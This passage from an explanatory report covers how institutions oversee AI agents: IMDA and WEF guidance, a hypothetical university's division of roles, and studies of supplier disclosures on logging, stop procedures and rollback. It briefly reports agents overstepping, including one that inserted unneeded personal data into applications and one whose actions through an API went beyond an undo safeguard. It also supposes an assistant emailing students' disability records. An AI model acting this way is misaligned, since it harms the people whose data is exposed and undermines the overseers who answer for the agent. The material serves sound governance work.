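IMDA prefers limits that software enforces outside the model, since blocking a tool is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department. A central system should issue these identities and track their permissions, so that the institution doesn't end up with forgotten agents. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

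Not every case study in the framework follows this advice, and one is evidently far from least privilege. Stability Solutions, a data company, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much of its information as possible, so that they can coordinate work across teams. Its public-facing agent has access to much less, but the internal agents choose what information it gets.

IMDA divides the work among four groups to keep people accountable. Leaders decide what agents may do and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams set minimum protections and look for weaknesses. Staff who use agents follow the rules and report problems. A person should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and the software should block such an action if no approver is available.

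IMDA also recommends checking the approvers. An approver who almost never rejects a request, or who answers within seconds, may be rubber-stamping. But a low rejection rate could also mean that most requests are harmless.

The technical controls include testing before release, a gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards. The AI consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a property company. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights and tried to extract information that each account wasn't authorised to access. For example, an employee with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel compared the replies with those that authorised accounts received.

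Such tests can reveal problems that a list of permissions would not show. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need, sometimes because it assumed it had to use everything it had received. The agent had permission to see those details, so no access control would have stopped it.

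An institution's responsibility to users starts with telling them, when they encounter an agent, that it is an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Staff who use agents at work also need training, and enough practice to do the job themselves when the agent is unavailable.

### The World Economic Forum's playbook and NIST's standards work

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a form to fill in. It is called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, and an institution completes one for each deployment. The same agent would have two profiles if it sorted mail in one office and checked invoices in another. A profile has seven sections:

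- the agent's identity, purpose and limits
- the workflow, systems and data involved
- the actions it may take, and which of them need a checkpoint
- the software that enforces those limits
- the test results required before release or any expansion
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- sign-offs and the date of the next review

Before the agent goes live, the institution must test that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and roll back its work. It also names an operations owner, who is on call to intervene, and a risk owner, who approves the agent's authority. If either owner wants to give the agent more authority later, they need new evidence and a new approval. When the institution retires the agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and reassigns its work.

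Employees build some agents themselves with simple tools, so these agents never go through purchasing. The World Economic Forum would require a profile once such an agent connects to the institution's main systems, works across teams or takes actions with significant consequences. The collected profiles can serve as a register of agents.

The playbook also includes a better way to detect tired reviewers than counting rejections. The institution gives reviewers practice cases with known answers and counts how many they get wrong.

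NIST's work is at an earlier stage. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the agency launched its initiative on February 17, with a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Comments were due by March 9 and April 2. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's AI centre planned sessions with financial, healthcare and education organisations to hear what makes agents hard to deploy.

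These documents gather views, so they don't give a university a checklist. But the identity project would start with agents inside organisations, which is most institutions' situation. Common standards would also help with the register, because an institution could ask every supplier for the same kind of agent identity instead of adapting to each product.

### Where the guidance stops

IMDA and the World Economic Forum both want a named owner for every agent, minimal access, a central list of agents, checkpoints before irreversible actions and a gradual expansion of authority. They differ somewhat on the checkpoints. IMDA expects a person to approve the riskiest actions, whereas the World Economic Forum accepts fixed software rules when there are too many actions for people to review. Software can easily check that a refund is under $50, but it can't judge whether a student has a good reason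 for a late essay.

Neither document gives many numbers, so an institution has to decide for itself how long to keep logs, how quickly a stop must take effect and how many practice cases a reviewer may get wrong. IMDA says nobody should be able to delete records of an agent's failures, but an institution covered by privacy law may have to delete some of them eventually.

The guidance also mostly leaves open how to resolve disputes between people or companies. The World Economic Forum tells institutions to settle in advance what happens if the operations owner and the risk owner disagree, but doesn't suggest whose decision should prevail. It offers no general rule for a deal between two organisations whose agents have conflicting limits. IMDA advises institutions to divide obligations with their suppliers by contract, but there is no accepted template for doing so. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty,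 2026), which draws on interviews with experts at AI companies and research organisations, finds no settled way to divide liability along the supply chain.

Complaints get the least attention. IMDA wants users to have a human contact for malfunctions and for decisions they are unhappy with. The World Economic Forum's profile has a section for incidents but none for complaints, and someone like Elena may not know there was an incident to report.

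### One university, two agents

Suppose a university in the EU wants two agents. One, an office assistant, will read staff email and calendars and draft replies. The other, a coding agent, will help the team that maintains the university's websites, including the one that holds student records. The university could divide the work as follows.

| Job | Office assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
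| Approve access | The head of the office that uses it, with the data protection officer if it handles student data | The head of software development, with the security team for any live system |
| Keep the register | The IT team that manages staff logins | The same team |
| Read the records | The security team for alerts, and an internal auditor for a monthly sample | The same people, plus the developer who reviews the code |
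| Stop the agent | The user, or the IT service desk at any hour | The developer, or the on-call engineer at any hour |
| Allow a restart | The risk owner, a senior manager outside the office | The same risk owner |
| Handle complaints | The university's complaints office, with power to order a correction | The same office, with technical help |

The head of the office approves the agent's access because that person knows what the job requires and will answer for the results. Someone else should read the records, because otherwise a person who gave the agent too much access would also be checking for the consequences. Line managers don't need routine access to the records, which would show them how staff spend their day.

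The service desk should be able to stop an agent without asking its owner, because the owner can be hard to reach on a Friday night and a false alarm might waste only an afternoon's work. Restarting is less urgent, so it can wait for the risk owner.

An entry in the register can be short. For the admissions office, it might record that the assistant reads the shared mailbox and drafts replies, that it needs approval to send anything, and that it may not open health or disciplinary files. The entry would also give the owner's name, the supplier's contact for logs, and the dates of the last stop test and the next review.

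The university could introduce the coding agent in stages, as GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, is doing. From October 2025, GovTech gave coding agents to its own employees for use on non-critical systems with less sensitive data, and at first it allowed no MCP connections. During that phase, it built central logging and a list of approved MCP servers. It is now extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. The university could start with its public events page and leave student records until it has tested its logs and stop procedure.

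An institution also has to decide how long each approval lasts. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks again in each new session before it edits files, but its users can approve a terminal command permanently for a project. That seems backwards, since a command can often do more damage than an edit. Tencent partly offsets this risk by requiring fresh approval when a previously approved command looks suspicious.

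For the office assistant, the university could copy Knovel's test. Someone would log in as a lecturer in one department and ask indirect questions about exam results in another. If the assistant answers, its access is too wide, regardless of the access recorded in the register.

The university can then rehearse its response to an incident. Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the assistant emails a list of students with disability adjustments to everyone on their course. One of those students, who has never used the assistant, rings the university. The service desk finds the assistant in the register, stops it and revokes its access. The security team retrieves the log and finds out who approved the message. The data protection officer normally has 72 hours to report the breach to the authority, and the complaints office has to answer the students. Nobody can recall the email, so during the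 rehearsal staff should also ask why the assistant could attach that list.

Many institutions probably couldn't complete this rehearsal yet. The ICO's findings on recruitment and the survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues both suggest this, though neither study counted registers or tested stop procedures. IMDA's case studies can't supply that evidence, because organisations chose which examples to share, and few would volunteer a failure.

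### What suppliers disclose

The university can name its own staff, but it needs the supplier to explain what the agent logs and which actions it can reverse. The 2025 AI Agent Index is the broadest check on what suppliers publish. Staufer and colleagues looked up 45 items of information for each of 30 agents, 13 of them for business workflows, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They used only public material and ran no experiments on the agents. The results are current as of December 31, 2025.

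The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that suppliers share far more about features than about safety. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and just four of the 30 made substantive comments. Many suppliers therefore did not use the opportunity to point to documents the researchers had missed.

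The index's key findings give no separate figures for rollback or complaints. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, dated August 2026, covers both. It reviews 63 public documents, of which 46 are research papers and 17 are other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One researcher judged how clearly each document described a set of controls. Under the strict rules used, retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, and a feedback form didn't count as contestability unless the document explained how someone would review the complaint.

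| Control | Clearly described | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or action records | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Rollback or other recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Where a row adds up to 62, the control didn't apply to one document. A reader could usually learn that the agent kept records, but seldom how to reverse or challenge an action. In the university's case, the security team would probably get its log, but the complaints office would find little information it could use.

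The study is a weak test of suppliers, though. Most of the documents are research papers, and there is little reason to describe a complaints process in a paper about how well an agent writes code. Only nine of the 63 are technical documentation or engineering notes. The pattern is the same among the 17 sources that aren't research papers, of which nine clearly describe monitoring or records, one describes a checkpoint and none describes recovery. But that is a small sample, and some of those sources are frameworks and commentaries rather than suppliers' documents.

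The results also warrant caution because no second researcher coded the documents independently. "Partly" was the most common verdict for four of the six controls in the table, and another reader might well have changed some of those verdicts to "clearly described". On the other hand, the study chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so a typical product page may reveal even less.

### Does a missing document mean a missing control?

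The main weakness of both studies is that they can miss controls that suppliers don't describe publicly. A supplier may keep its emergency procedures private so that attackers can't plan around them, or put its recovery terms in contracts that only customers see. The 25 agents without published safety results may include some that their makers tested thoroughly.

Documents can also make a control look better than it is. Railway's 48-hour undo covered its website but not the API that the agent used at PocketOS, so a researcher who read only about the website would have recorded a working safeguard.

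*When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests distinguishing between controls that have been documented, controls that researchers have seen operate, and controls that changed the outcome, which published accounts often conflate. Reading more documents will only show which controls have been documented. To test whether controls operate and change outcomes, researchers could give many agents the same tasks in test accounts. They could press stop when an agent is halfway through deleting a folder of messages, count how many more disappear, and try to restore them. They could also send a complaint from someone who has never used the agent and time the reply. At least two people should score the results independently.

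Suppliers could also let outsiders inspect material they don't want to publish. Mohanty recommends that leading AI companies and major deployers make voluntary commitments, backed by independent verification and certification. An institution would get a usable answer without seeing the supplier's security procedures. The institution would still need to know what the certifier checked, because TRUSTe's certificates were poor predictors of which websites were trustworthy.

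The university can run a small version of the tests on a spare mailbox before it buys, and it has the most influence over a supplier before it signs. IMDA advises institutions to ask for features such as narrow access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the supplier can't provide them, the institution should consider another product or give the agent a smaller job.

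### Answers to get in writing

Before it signs, the university should get written answers to these questions:

- **Which permissions does the agent need, and can we narrow them for each user and task?** Only 17 of the 63 documents clearly described the limits on an agent's authority.
- **Which actions wait for approval, and does software outside the model enforce this?** Only six documents clearly placed a checkpoint before consequential actions, and IMDA warns against relying on instructions to the model.
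- **What do you log, how long do you keep it, and can we export it?** Monitoring was the best-documented control, but neither IMDA nor the World Economic Forum sets a retention period.
- **Does your stop procedure also cancel access tokens and queued jobs, and when did you last test it?** The World Economic Forum wants the pause, revocation and rollback tested before the agent goes live.
- **Which actions can we undo, for how long, and does that include actions through the API?** Only two documents clearly described recovery, and Railway's safeguard didn't cover the route the agent took.
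- **Who has tested this version of the agent, and may we see the results?** The index found no published internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents.
- **Will you tell us before you change the model or its tools?** IMDA recommends a new review after such changes, which an institution can't start if it doesn't know about them.
- **If someone who has never used the agent complains, who will find the records, and by when?** Only one document clearly described contestability, and it wasn't about a working agent.
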